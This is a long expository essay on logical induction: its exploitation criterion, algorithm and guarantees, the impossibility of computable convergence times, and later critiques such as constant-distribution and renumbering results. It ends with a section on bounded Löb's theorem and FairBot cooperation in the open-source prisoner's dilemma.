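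To define exploitation, Garrabrant and colleagues need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. They use *worlds*, which assign true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, but nothing in Dₙ has ruled them out yet. Let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value, in world W, of everything the trader holds after n days, including cash spent and received. The trader *exploits* the market if the set

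{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, there is a limit to how much the trader could ever have lost, but no limit to how much it could have gained.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, and its shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10 onwards, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is ahead by n/2 dollars. Its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains grow without bound, so it exploits the market.

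A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader doesn't need to know which is true or what they mean.

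A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader may still win money from such a market, as long as its winnings are bounded. This allowance makes the criterion achievable, because some trader will always happen to bet correctly on a fact that the prices don't yet reflect. It also makes the criterion very tolerant of early mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. A market that prices "0 = 1" at a full dollar on each of its first 10^100 days can therefore be a logical inductor. The adviser's objection about unjustified certainty applies to this paper too.

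### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a market that satisfies the criterion. On day n, their algorithm does the following.

1. **List the traders.** It goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each pair defines a trader that runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and makes no trade if the program hasn't finished. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader k joins the market on day k, so there are only n traders to deal with.
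2. **Cap their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a version that scales down its trades whenever it might otherwise lose more than b dollars in some plausible world.
3. **Combine them.** It adds up the trades of all these versions, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The result is a single combined trader.
4. **Find a price.** It searches for prices at which the combined trader's trades that day will gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, and publishes them.

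Step 4 always succeeds because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The proof uses a rule that adjusts any list of prices. For each sentence, the rule adds the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, but keeps the result between $0 and $1. Since the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. If the trader would still buy a sentence at those prices, the price must already be $1, so the purchase can't make money. If it would sell, the price must be $0, so the sale can't make money either. These prices might not be exact fractions, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

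The combined trader's total gain is always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1, and this implies that no individual trader can exploit the market. Suppose trader k could do so without ever losing as much as b dollars. The version with budget b would then make the same trades as trader k, and the combined trader would receive 2^(−k−b) of its unlimited gains. The other versions can cost the combined trader at most $2 in total, because that is the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. The combined trader's gains would therefore be unlimited, which contradicts the limit of $1.

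Two of these steps use brute force. To cap the budgets, the algorithm has to consider every combination of true and false for the sentences that the traders mention, or about 10^30 combinations for 100 sentences. The search for prices is larger still, with about 10^200 ways to price 100 sentences even if the algorithm tried only whole numbers of cents. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They describe the runtime as "abysmal" and the whole account as theoretically interesting but impractical.

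### The main guarantees

Most of the paper's theorems have the same kind of proof. If the prices lacked some desirable property, an efficiently computable trader could exploit the market by betting against those prices, but no such trader can exploit it.

The simplest theorem is that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. Suppose a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Its gains would grow without bound. The full proof replaces these abrupt decisions with continuous ones. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar traders to show that the limiting prices are coherent, meaning that the prices of provable sentences approach 1, those of refutable sentences approach 0, and the rules of probability hold for the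 rest.

A logical inductor never becomes completely certain about a sentence that its axioms can neither prove nor refute, because the sentence's price ends up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on. The trader would spend no more than $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares, and the sentence would still be true in some plausible world.

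Other theorems concern patterns that the market can learn before it has proofs. *Provability induction* is the result that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 for any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that some program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Each claim of the form "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. For large enough n, the market gives the nth claim a high price on day n, even if the program would take until day 2^n to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

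Garrabrant and colleagues call this learning "in a timely manner". They define this to mean that for every ε > 0 there is some day N after which the price of the nth sentence on day n is always within ε of the right value. The definition places no limit on N, as they point out. A market that took 10^100 days to notice a pattern could meet it, though that wouldn't be timely in the ordinary sense. The word does fit what happens after day N, when the market stays ahead of the proofs, possibly by an enormous and growing margin.

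The theorem about statistical patterns applies to π. A list of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency p if, in the long run, a proportion p of the sentences is true, both in the whole list and in every infinite selection that an efficient method could make from it, even a method that uses the market's prices. For such a list, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. Let φₙ be "the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7". A program can write these sentences down quickly, because 10^n has only n + 1 digits. If the list is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the market's price for φₙ on day n approaches 10 cents.

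The question about the 10^100th digit is sentence number 100 on this list. The theorem allows any price on finitely many early days, so this sentence's price on day 100 could be $0 or $1. The market also has very little evidence by then, because a deductive process that has reached only proofs of up to 100 characters will have settled hardly any sentences on the list. The market would have more evidence on a later day, but the theorem doesn't specify how many days would be enough.

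A logical inductor can look badly wrong even when it is behaving well. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a block is true if one particular remote digit of π is even. The best price for each sentence is 50 cents, which represents a probability of 50%. But if the block of a billion turns out to be true, the inductor has given 50% to a billion true sentences in a row. Its long-run record will swing back and forth forever. The paper therefore guarantees good calibration only when the proportion of true sentences settles down, or when the inductor learns the earlier results before making its next prediction.

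Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and count 12 that their algorithm satisfies. It can't satisfy the requirement that a reasoner approach certainty in a general claim as it sees more and more confirmed instances, and eventually all of them. No computable method can combine this with coherence in the limit. It was therefore not obvious beforehand that any method could satisfy these 12 properties, particularly since the two earlier algorithms had seemed hard to combine.

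### Why nobody can calculate how long to wait

No program can compute, for every sentence, a day by which its probability will be close to its limit. If one could, users would know how long to wait and might accept a slow method. The impossibility holds for any computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for provable sentences and 0 for refutable ones, as long as the axioms are consistent and strong enough to describe computations.

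1. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ, a day w(φ) on which the price of φ is within 1/4 of its limit.
2. This gives a test for sentences. Calculate w(φ), look at the price of φ on that day, and answer "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise.
3. If φ is provable, its limit is 1, so its price on that day is at least 3/4 and the test answers "yes". If φ is refutable, its limit is 0, so the price is at most 1/4 and the test answers "no". The test may give either answer for sentences that are neither provable nor refutable.
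4. Now write a program D that applies the test to the sentence "D prints 1" and does the opposite of what the test predicts. If the test answers "yes", D prints 0, and if it answers "no", D prints 1. (Programs can refer to their own code, so such a D exists.)
5. If the test answers "yes", D prints 0. The axioms can prove this by following D's calculation step by step, so "D prints 1" is refutable and the test should have answered "no". If the test answers "no", D prints 1, so the sentence is provable and the test should have answered "yes". Both cases are impossible, so no program can calculate w.

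This also confirms what Open Philanthropy's reviewer suspected about *Inductive Coherence*. If a program could decide whether M(n, φ) is within 1/4 of its limit, someone could calculate w by trying n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program returned yes.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result about logical inductors. They show that no computable function can give, for every provable sentence and every ε > 0, a day after which the sentence's price stays above 1 − ε, even if the function may give any day at all for other sentences. If there were such a function, a program could use it to decide whether any sentence φ is provable, which no program can do. The program would run two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a day on which φ's price was lower than the function allows for a provable sentence. If φ is provable, only the first search succeeds. If φ is unprovable,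 its price approaches a limit below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds.

When a logical inductor's price for a sentence is 99 cents, there is in general no way to calculate whether that price is near its final value. This is the strongest objection to treating a logical inductor as an answer to questions about particular sentences. It is more serious than a slow running time, because a faster computer or a cleverer version of the algorithm wouldn't help.

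The same argument shows that no computable method that is coherent in the limit has a calculable waiting time, so it would be unreasonable to demand one from a rival theory. Guarantees about finite times must therefore concern something other than closeness to the limit. The theorems about patterns are candidates, since a price of 10 cents for a remote digit can be sensible long before it moves to 0 or 1. But those theorems also hold only after some unspecified day N.

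### Bounding mistakes instead of time

The blogger nostalgebraist criticised the paper along these lines in a Tumblr essay and later, writing as IAFF User 240, explained the complaint more precisely in a forum discussion. The definition of exploitation depends on whether a trader can make an unlimited profit, not on how quickly the market "plugs the hole" that makes the profit possible. The market eventually deals with each trader, but there need not be any day by which it has dealt with all of them, because on day n the algorithm does not yet include the traders numbered above n.

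If the algorithm stopped adding traders after trader number 10^100, it would no longer satisfy the logical induction criterion, and the theorems that depend on all efficiently computable traders would no longer apply. But it would publish the same prices as the original algorithm for the first 10^100 days. The quality of those prices therefore can't depend on whether the algorithm satisfies the criterion.

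Nostalgebraist compared the algorithm to finding where a curve crosses zero by trying every fraction in an arbitrary order and keeping the best one so far. Newton's method instead starts with a guess and repeatedly uses the slope of the curve to improve it. Both eventually get as close as anyone likes, so a proof of convergence doesn't distinguish the useful method from the useless one.

One defender of the paper replied that much of theoretical computer science is about limits, and that *Logical Induction* should count as an existence proof. It was meant to show that a computable reasoner can have all these properties, which nobody had known. The defender compared it to statistical learning theory, where a central theorem is that a learner can succeed by choosing whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on its training examples, provided that the set of possible rules is not too rich. Finding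 the best rule for a neural network can be extremely hard, but people train networks successfully with gradient descent, a simpler method that repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce the error. There might likewise be practical methods related to logical induction.

The claim about existence is right, and it answers anyone who thinks the paper failed at its own task. The comparison with learning theory is less convincing, because its theorems often specify how many examples are enough. Suppose a learner has 1,000 possible rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks any rule that fits 100 random examples. The chance that a given rule with an error rate of 10% or more fits all 100 is at most 0.9^100, so the chance that any such rule does is at most 1,000 times that, or about 2.7%. The learner can be 97% sure of having a rule that is wrong less than 10% of the time. There is no such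 calculation for the day on which a logical inductor's price for a digit of π becomes reasonable.

Another reply was that nostalgebraist was asking for too much. No reasoner could reach a day after which every trader's possible winnings are small. On any given day, the market still prices some true sentence at 1 cent or less, and some trader has that sentence written into its program. That trader can turn 1 cent into a dollar without any difficult reasoning. It is more sensible to limit each trader's total winnings, much as researchers in online learning often count a learner's mistakes instead of predicting when they will occur.

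The proof that the algorithm works already contains a bound of this kind. The combined trader gains less than $1, and it receives 2^(−k−b) of the gains of trader k with budget b, less at most $2 for everyone else's losses. So if trader k never loses as much as b dollars after it joins, it can never gain more than

3 · 2^(k+b)

dollars from then on. For trader 20 with a budget of $1, the limit is about $6.3 million. If this trader gains at least 10 cents whenever it bets on a certain kind of mistake, it can do so at most 63 million times.

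This bound holds on every day, not just in the limit, so not all of the algorithm's guarantees are asymptotic. It also gives a reason to care about the order of the traders, because the bound for trader 1,000 is about 6 · 10^301 dollars, which is no protection. If the list started with short programs, the market would learn simple patterns with relatively few mistakes, and there are good reasons to expect simple patterns to be the most useful. But Garrabrant and colleagues allow any order, and their theorems still hold if every useful trader comes after a trillion useless ones.

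The bound doesn't remove the difficulty about time, though. It covers only the mistakes that a trader bets on. A trader with a small budget may have to wait for one bet to pay off before placing the next, and the market can make many similar mistakes in the meantime. The permitted mistakes could also all come early, which is when a person would be using the market.

### Versions that need less computing power

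An ideal method may lose more than some accuracy when it is made practical. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* considers agents that try to predict the next digit in a stream of 0s and 1s drawn from a countable family of possible streams. If computing power doesn't matter, two strategies always work. An agent can list the possible streams, perhaps in order of simplicity, and predict using the first that fits the data, or it can use Bayesian learning. Belot concludes that both strategies become severely limiting once computation is taken into account. A strategy that is ideal with unlimited computing power may therefore be a poor model for agents whose computing power is limited.

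Garrabrant and colleagues suggest several ways to weaken their own method. The easiest is to change which traders count as efficient. A market that had to resist only linear-time traders, instead of all polynomial-time traders, would be faster but, in their words, "dumber". It would lose some of the properties in the paper, because only slower traders can detect some of the patterns. The list of linear-time traders is still infinite, so the theorems would still be about the limit.

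A finite list of traders would give much better bounds. Suppose the market has to resist 1,000 chosen traders, each with a budget of $1 and a weight of 1/1,000 in the combined trader. The combined trader still gains less than $1, so by the same reasoning as before, no single trader can win more than $1,999, however long the market runs. But the guarantees would be less general. Provability induction covers every list of theorems that a program can write down quickly, and its proof needs a separate trader for each list and each level of accuracy. With 1,000 traders, the market is only certain to learn what those 1,000 can detect, so someone has to choose them well. The result is closer to an ordinary machine-learning system than to a general theory of good reasoning.

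Even this market has to find suitable prices every day, and brute force is impractical. Garrabrant and colleagues propose using standard approximation methods such as gradient descent, with very fast traders and a limited subject matter. They call it an empirical question whether the resulting system would learn to respect logical patterns. The proof might also fail if prices are approximate. The original algorithm limits the combined trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars, and these limits add up to less than $1. If approximate prices let it gain 1 cent every day, its total gain would keep growing forever, and the market could be exploited.

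None of these changes lets the reasoner decide what to think about, or weigh the effort of thinking as Savage wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their algorithm has no obvious way to concentrate on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, or to stop when further work is no longer worthwhile. They speculate that a separate program could make these decisions and consult a partly trained logical inductor about which mathematical facts are related.

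## Results that count against the definition of a logical inductor

People who complain about limits and running time mostly accept the definition of a logical inductor and question how useful it is. Some later theorems bear on whether the definition is right. Unlike an ordinary objection to a proof, such as one in Open Philanthropy's reviews, these theorems do not cast doubt on the 2016 proof.

### A gap in a proof

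Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show that long delays in feedback can make bad forecasters look good. In their example, forecasters predict one fair coin once, a second 10 times, a third 100 times and so on, and they see each coin only after making all their predictions about it. The best prediction is always 50%. But each coin counts for about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together, so whenever the latest coin lands heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has a better record than one who always predicts 50%.

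Their algorithm therefore compares two forecasters only on a sparse list of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one. Lemma 7 of the reviewed version was, roughly, that no rival can gain an unlimited lead over the best forecaster on such a list. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found several problems with its proof. For example, the proof relied on an inequality about the chance that a rival's lead reaches some threshold. The inequality holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, but the proof used one that depended on the number of comparisons so far, which is random. In the reviewer's extreme example, the threshold is the lead itself, so the lead always reaches it, although the inequality would give a probability below 1.

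The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed, and suggested proving the bound separately for each fixed number of comparisons. The current version does this and adds up the probabilities, whose sum stays small because the algorithm requires a rival to prove slightly more with each extra comparison. The reviewer also worried that the list of comparisons might reveal information about the future. A footnote now explains that only earlier observations determine when each comparison begins. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications, but the main theorem still stands.

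In Lakatos's terms, the extreme threshold is a local counterexample. The repair resembles the one the teacher makes in *Proofs and Refutations* after a pupil removes triangles in the wrong order.

A second reviewer questioned the paper's claim that no forecaster can keep its *average regret* low in the coin example. Regret is a forecaster's extra loss compared with the best expert, and the reviewer believed that always predicting 50% keeps it low. The reviewer and the paper were using different definitions of regret. If the loss is the squared error, predicting 50% loses 1/4 each time, while a gambler who always predicts heads or always predicts tails loses 1/2 on average, so 50% does better than either gambler chosen in advance. The paper instead compares the forecaster with whichever gambler did better once the results are known. After three coins and 111 predictions, the 50% forecaster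 has lost 27.75, and the gambler who got the third coin right has lost at most 11. The paper's argument is correct for its definition, but no proof can show that this definition is the right way to measure a forecaster.

### The limit of a logical inductor

A logical inductor's prices approach limits that obey the laws of probability. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 post by a researcher writing as Diffractor, proves that a market publishing these limiting prices every day would fail the logical induction criterion, as would any other market whose prices never change. This is surprising because it would be natural to expect the limiting prices to be the best of all, both because they obey the laws of probability and because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in a technical sense, a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs more than its current ones.

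The argument is simplest for sentences about an infinite string of 0s and 1s that the market never gets to see. (The post *what are universal inductors again* constructs logical inductors for this setting, called *universal inductors*.)

1. Arrange the sentences in a tree. The first level contains "the string starts with 0" and "the string starts with 1". The second level has four sentences, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and level m has 2^m. Exactly one sentence at each level is true.
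2. The prices at each level must add up to $1. If they added up to 90 cents, a trader could buy one share of each every day and be certain of a 10-cent profit each time. If they added up to more than $1, a trader could profit by selling.
3. Level 10 has 1,024 sentences, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. A trader can buy at least 1,024 shares of it for $1.
4. Consider a trader that works through the tree, one sentence a day. Each day it sells the previous day's shares and spends $1 on the next sentence. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back and never has more than $1 at risk.
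5. On the day when it holds the cheap sentence from level 10, its shares are worth at least $1,024 in any world where that sentence is true, a gain of at least $1,023. At level 20 the possible gain is over $1 million. The trader's losses never exceed $1 and its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

This trader repeatedly buys a sentence and sells it back at the same price before it is decided, so it never collects any winnings. The definition of exploitation nevertheless counts what the sentence might be worth while the trader holds it. A real logical inductor can resist this trader because its prices move. The sentence's price might fall between the day the trader buys it and the next day, so that the trader sells at a loss.

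The trader's strategy works against any constant prices, computable or not, so computability has nothing to do with why the limit fails. The 2016 paper does define a market as a computable sequence of prices, and no program can compute the limiting prices. But dismissing the result on those grounds would be close to monster-barring, which means excluding a counterexample by definition.

Diffractor concluded that the criterion is too strong. Its two main demands are that nobody can make an unlimited profit that is certain in every possible world, and that the market doesn't severely underprice anything that might be true. The limiting prices meet the first demand but fail the second, so Diffractor located the flaw in the second.

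The result contradicts the intuition that a reasoner's final opinions should be at least as reasonable as its provisional ones. This makes it a candidate for a heuristic falsifier, though the intuition is not an informal theorem. In August 2026 a commenter in an online discussion of probability gave the result as their reason for abandoning logical induction, but wondered whether they gave up on ideas too easily. Lakatos's pupils disagreed about the same question when one of them wanted to drop Euler's formula as soon as the hollow cube appeared.

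### Two weaker criteria

The post suggests two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. The first is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability, according to some suitable measure. This might help because it seems harsh to criticise a reasoner for underpricing a single world that no program can print. For example, consider the path that starts at the top of the tree and always takes the lower-priced branch. The price at least halves at every step, so the trader's gains are unlimited in the one world that the path picks out. But no program can print this path, because by a theorem in *Logical Induction*, the prices along any printable path stay above some positive number.

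This proposal depends heavily on the choice of measure. The trader buys every sentence in the tree, so in every world it holds the true sentence at each level for a day. Its gains are therefore unlimited in every world whose sentence prices approach zero. There are few exceptions. Because the prices at each level add up to $1, at most 10 worlds can keep all their prices at 10 cents or more, and at most 100 can keep theirs at 1 cent or more. If fair coin flips determined the string, the trader's gains would be unlimited with probability 1, and the limiting prices would still fail. The proposal stops this trader only if the measure concentrates on the exceptions, for example by giving all its weight to strings that a program can print.

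The second proposal requires the trader's value to tend to infinity, not just reach higher and higher peaks. This rules out the trader in the proof, which is down $1 on most days in any given world. But a commenter on the post sketched a different trader that would defeat any constant prices even under this rule. It looks for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that φ₁ costs at most 50 cents, "φ₁ and φ₂" at most 25, "φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃" at most 12.5, and so on. By spending 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, it buys at least one share of each and never spends more than $1 in total. The trader keeps every share, and in a world where all the sentences are true, each share is worth $1, so its value tends to infinity.

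The trader can observe prices only approximately, so it may find that one of these combinations costs more than it estimated. If so, it sells the affected shares for what it paid and tries another sentence. The commenter thought the remaining details were routine but did not write out a full proof.

Adopting both proposals would protect the limiting prices if the measure also came from those prices. Any trade at fixed, coherent prices has an average value of zero under those prices. Suppose a trader never loses more than $1, but the value of its trades tends to infinity in worlds with a total probability of 1%. On some day that value would exceed $1,000 in at least half of those worlds, adding at least $5 to the average. Losses elsewhere could subtract at most $1, so the average could not be zero. However, which gains count would then depend on the market's own probabilities. If a market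 gave probability 0 to something that might well be true, no trader's gains from it would count.

The post's version of the tree for arithmetic used statements about consistency, and the same commenter pointed out that some of its branches are impossible. "Peano's axioms are consistent with the claim that they are consistent" implies "Peano's axioms are consistent", so no possible world makes the first true and the second false. This is another local counterexample, and the commenter fixed the tree by using self-referential sentences instead.

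### One rule for every deductive process

In a later forum discussion, another researcher called the result puzzling but "far from damning", and described unpublished work, with most of the proof due to Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. The theorem is about rules that set prices based on what the deductive process has proved so far. If such a rule satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also satisfies the original criterion for every deductive process. The researcher was working from memory and warned that the theorem might need extra technical assumptions. When someone later asked whether the work had been written up, the answer was "not yet", so it is weaker evidence than a published proof.

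Constant prices can't work for every deductive process. One process might prove that the first digit of the string is 1, while another proves that it is 0. A rule that ignores these proofs gives the same price in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them. Constant prices can succeed only if someone who already knows the answers tailors the prices to a particular process.

The 2016 theorem is that for any deductive process there is a logical inductor. This allows a different market for each process, including one designed with foreknowledge of that process. The *universal* version of the criterion requires one rule that works for all deductive processes. The researcher thought the paper should have used this version because logical induction is interesting only when it is universal. The change would not weaken the main result, since the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues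 already works for any deductive process it is given.

This response is closer to lemma-incorporation than to monster-barring, because it turns a feature of the existing construction into an explicit condition. It excludes constant prices because they cannot respond to new proofs, which is a good reason, since the informal problem was about a reasoner who is still working things out. If the unpublished theorem is correct, Diffractor's result counts against using the criterion to test a single sequence of prices, but counts little against using it to test a method for producing them.

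### Stronger traders on fewer days

Another result concerns the claim that the definition models a reasoner with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders for mathematical convenience. The post *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice "rather arbitrary" and proves that a market resisting polynomial-time traders contains another market that resists exponential-time traders.

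The second market's prices on day n are the original's prices on day 2^(2^n), so its first five days are the original's days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4,294,967,296. The deductive process skips ahead in the same way.

1. Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit the renumbered market. On its nth day it would need at most c · 2^(n^c) steps, for some constant c.
2. Design a second trader for the original market. It copies the first trader on days 4, 16, 256 and so on, and does nothing on other days.
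3. The second trader runs in polynomial time. On day 2^(2^n) it may use at least 2^(2^n) steps, which is eventually far more than it needs. If c is 2, then by the fifth of these days it needs about 67 million steps, and the day number is about 4.3 billion.
4. The second trader makes the same gains as the first, so it exploits the original market. This is impossible, because the original is a logical inductor.

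The converse is false. A market might resist exponential-time traders on these selected days but set arbitrary prices on all the others, in which case its prices might never converge.

Under the definition of a logical inductor, the difference between polynomial and exponential time can depend on how someone numbers the days, even though that difference is usually fundamental in complexity theory. This is possible because the time limit depends on the day number and applies only to the traders, not to the market.

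The renumbered market also resists polynomial-time traders, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader. It is therefore a logical inductor in the original sense, relative to the faster deductive process. Its prices on day 100 are the original market's prices on day 2^(2^100), a number with about 4 × 10^29 digits. So we cannot infer how much computation went into a price from the fact that it comes from day 100 of a logical inductor. This is a further problem for applying the theorem about digits of π to a reasoner with a fixed amount of time.

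The definition is still worth studying. Renumbering speeds up the proofs as well as the market, so the market can still learn patterns before it sees the proofs. The definition therefore models a reasoner that can predict what it will later prove, but not one with a given computing budget. Renumbering is a heuristic counterexample to the 2016 theorem. It refutes the broader claim about limited reasoners only if "limited" means having a fixed computing budget, as it did for Savage's person betting on a remote digit.

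### Averages of logical inductors

Eisenstat also asked whether the average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample. It averages an ordinary logical inductor with a stronger one that even traders with much more computing time can't exploit. The example uses sentences about the ordinary inductor's own prices, such as "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". The ordinary inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The stronger one has enough time to work out which are true, so its prices approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The average is then close to 75 cents for every true sentence and 25 cents for every false one. A trader can buy the sentences priced near 75 cents and sell those priced near 25, gaining about 25 cents each time.

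The average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor, and the criterion is right to exclude such averages. This may seem to be another result against the definition, because the average of two coherent probability assignments is always coherent. But a forecaster who keeps giving a probability of 75% to things that always turn out to be true is missing a pattern that anyone could learn from the record. The intuition that averaging two good forecasters must produce a third should be abandoned, as was the intuition that a whole must be larger than any of its parts in the case of infinite collections.

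## Cooperation between programs: carrying a theorem over to bounded agents

Researchers can sometimes answer the objection that a theorem assumes unlimited computing power by proving a new theorem without that assumption. They did this for a result about cooperation, where the informal problem is whether two agents that can read each other's code can safely cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

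Each player in this game either cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) sets the payoffs at 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player therefore gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Under ordinary game theory, each player should defect, although both would do better if both cooperated.

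A program that can read its opponent's code can base its choice on that code. The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If two people each submit CliqueBot, neither can gain by switching to another program, because the remaining CliqueBot would defect and leave the new program with a payoff of at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz named such a stable pair a *program equilibrium* in 2004.

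CliqueBot is too fragile to be much use. It defects against a copy of itself with one extra comment, or against a program that does the same thing in another programming language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two programs that both did this would simulate each other forever.

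### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof from Peano's axioms that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its choice depends on what the opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. If everything the axioms imply about programs is true, FairBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

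Without this condition, FairBot could cooperate with an opponent that defects. Suppose a version of FairBot used the ω-inconsistent system that adds to Peano's axioms the claim that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from those axioms. An opponent that cooperates if and only if Peano's axioms prove 0 = 1 will always defect, assuming those axioms are consistent. But this FairBot would falsely prove that the opponent cooperates, and would therefore cooperate with it.

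It is harder to see what two ordinary FairBots do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □φ be the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof from Peano's axioms. Löb's theorem is:

If Peano's axioms prove □φ → φ, then they prove φ.

The statement □φ → φ means "if φ is provable, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this statement only when they can also prove φ, even though it sounds harmless for any φ. This limit causes trouble for agents that try to trust their own proofs.

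Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so □A → B. Similarly, □B → A. The axioms can prove both facts from the programs' code.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
3. It follows that □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B", so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

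The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence to avoid an endless regress. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then both FairBots cooperate". Suppose Ψ is provable. Then the fact that Ψ is provable is itself provable from the axioms, and combining these two proofs gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate. By step 3, they do cooperate. This argument proves that if Ψ is provable, then both FairBots cooperate, which is Ψ itself. Ψ is therefore provable, so both FairBots cooperate.

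FairBot may search through all possible proofs, of which there are infinitely many, so a real program would search forever against an opponent that always defects. The agents in the paper's proofs are arithmetical formulas rather than programs. Barasz and colleagues call this substitution a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by asserting, without proof, that all their theorems also hold for programs with suitable limits on proof length.

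### A finite search

Let FairBot_k be a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. It might behave quite differently from the original. It seems that two copies would defect against each other, because to cooperate, the first would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, and no such chain would fit within the limit. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether the two would cooperate, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

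Critch's answer was a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which the Journal of Symbolic Logic published in a later form in 2019. Let □ₙφ mean that φ has a proof of at most n characters. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a computable function f that sets the limit on proof length:

If the proof system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is some number k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

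For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate with each other, and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the theorem's premise is true. The two programs therefore cooperate for every large enough k.

The proof system must be able to describe every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols, and let proofs define abbreviations. The function f must also grow fast enough, because Critch's argument uses proofs that other proofs exist, and these may be longer than the originals. Critch expects their length to be roughly proportional to that of the originals in practical systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

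The logarithm appears because the reasoning is the same for every k. A proof can give the argument once in general form and then substitute the particular k, which takes only 333 binary digits to write when k is 10^100. FairBot_k's limit grows much faster than the length of this proof, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

Critch also proves a version for programs that are not copies. Roughly, any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other, provided that their limits on proof length are large enough and increase with the length of the opponent's code. FairBot's main advantage over CliqueBot therefore carries over to the bounded case.

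### How large the limit must be

The theorem doesn't give a value for k̂. As a made-up example, suppose the proof of cooperation takes 1,000,000 + 1,000 · log₂ k characters. A limit of about 1.02 million would then be enough. If the first number were 10^100 instead, the limit would have to be more than 10^100, and the theorem would still hold. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists the size of k as an open problem for mathematicians.

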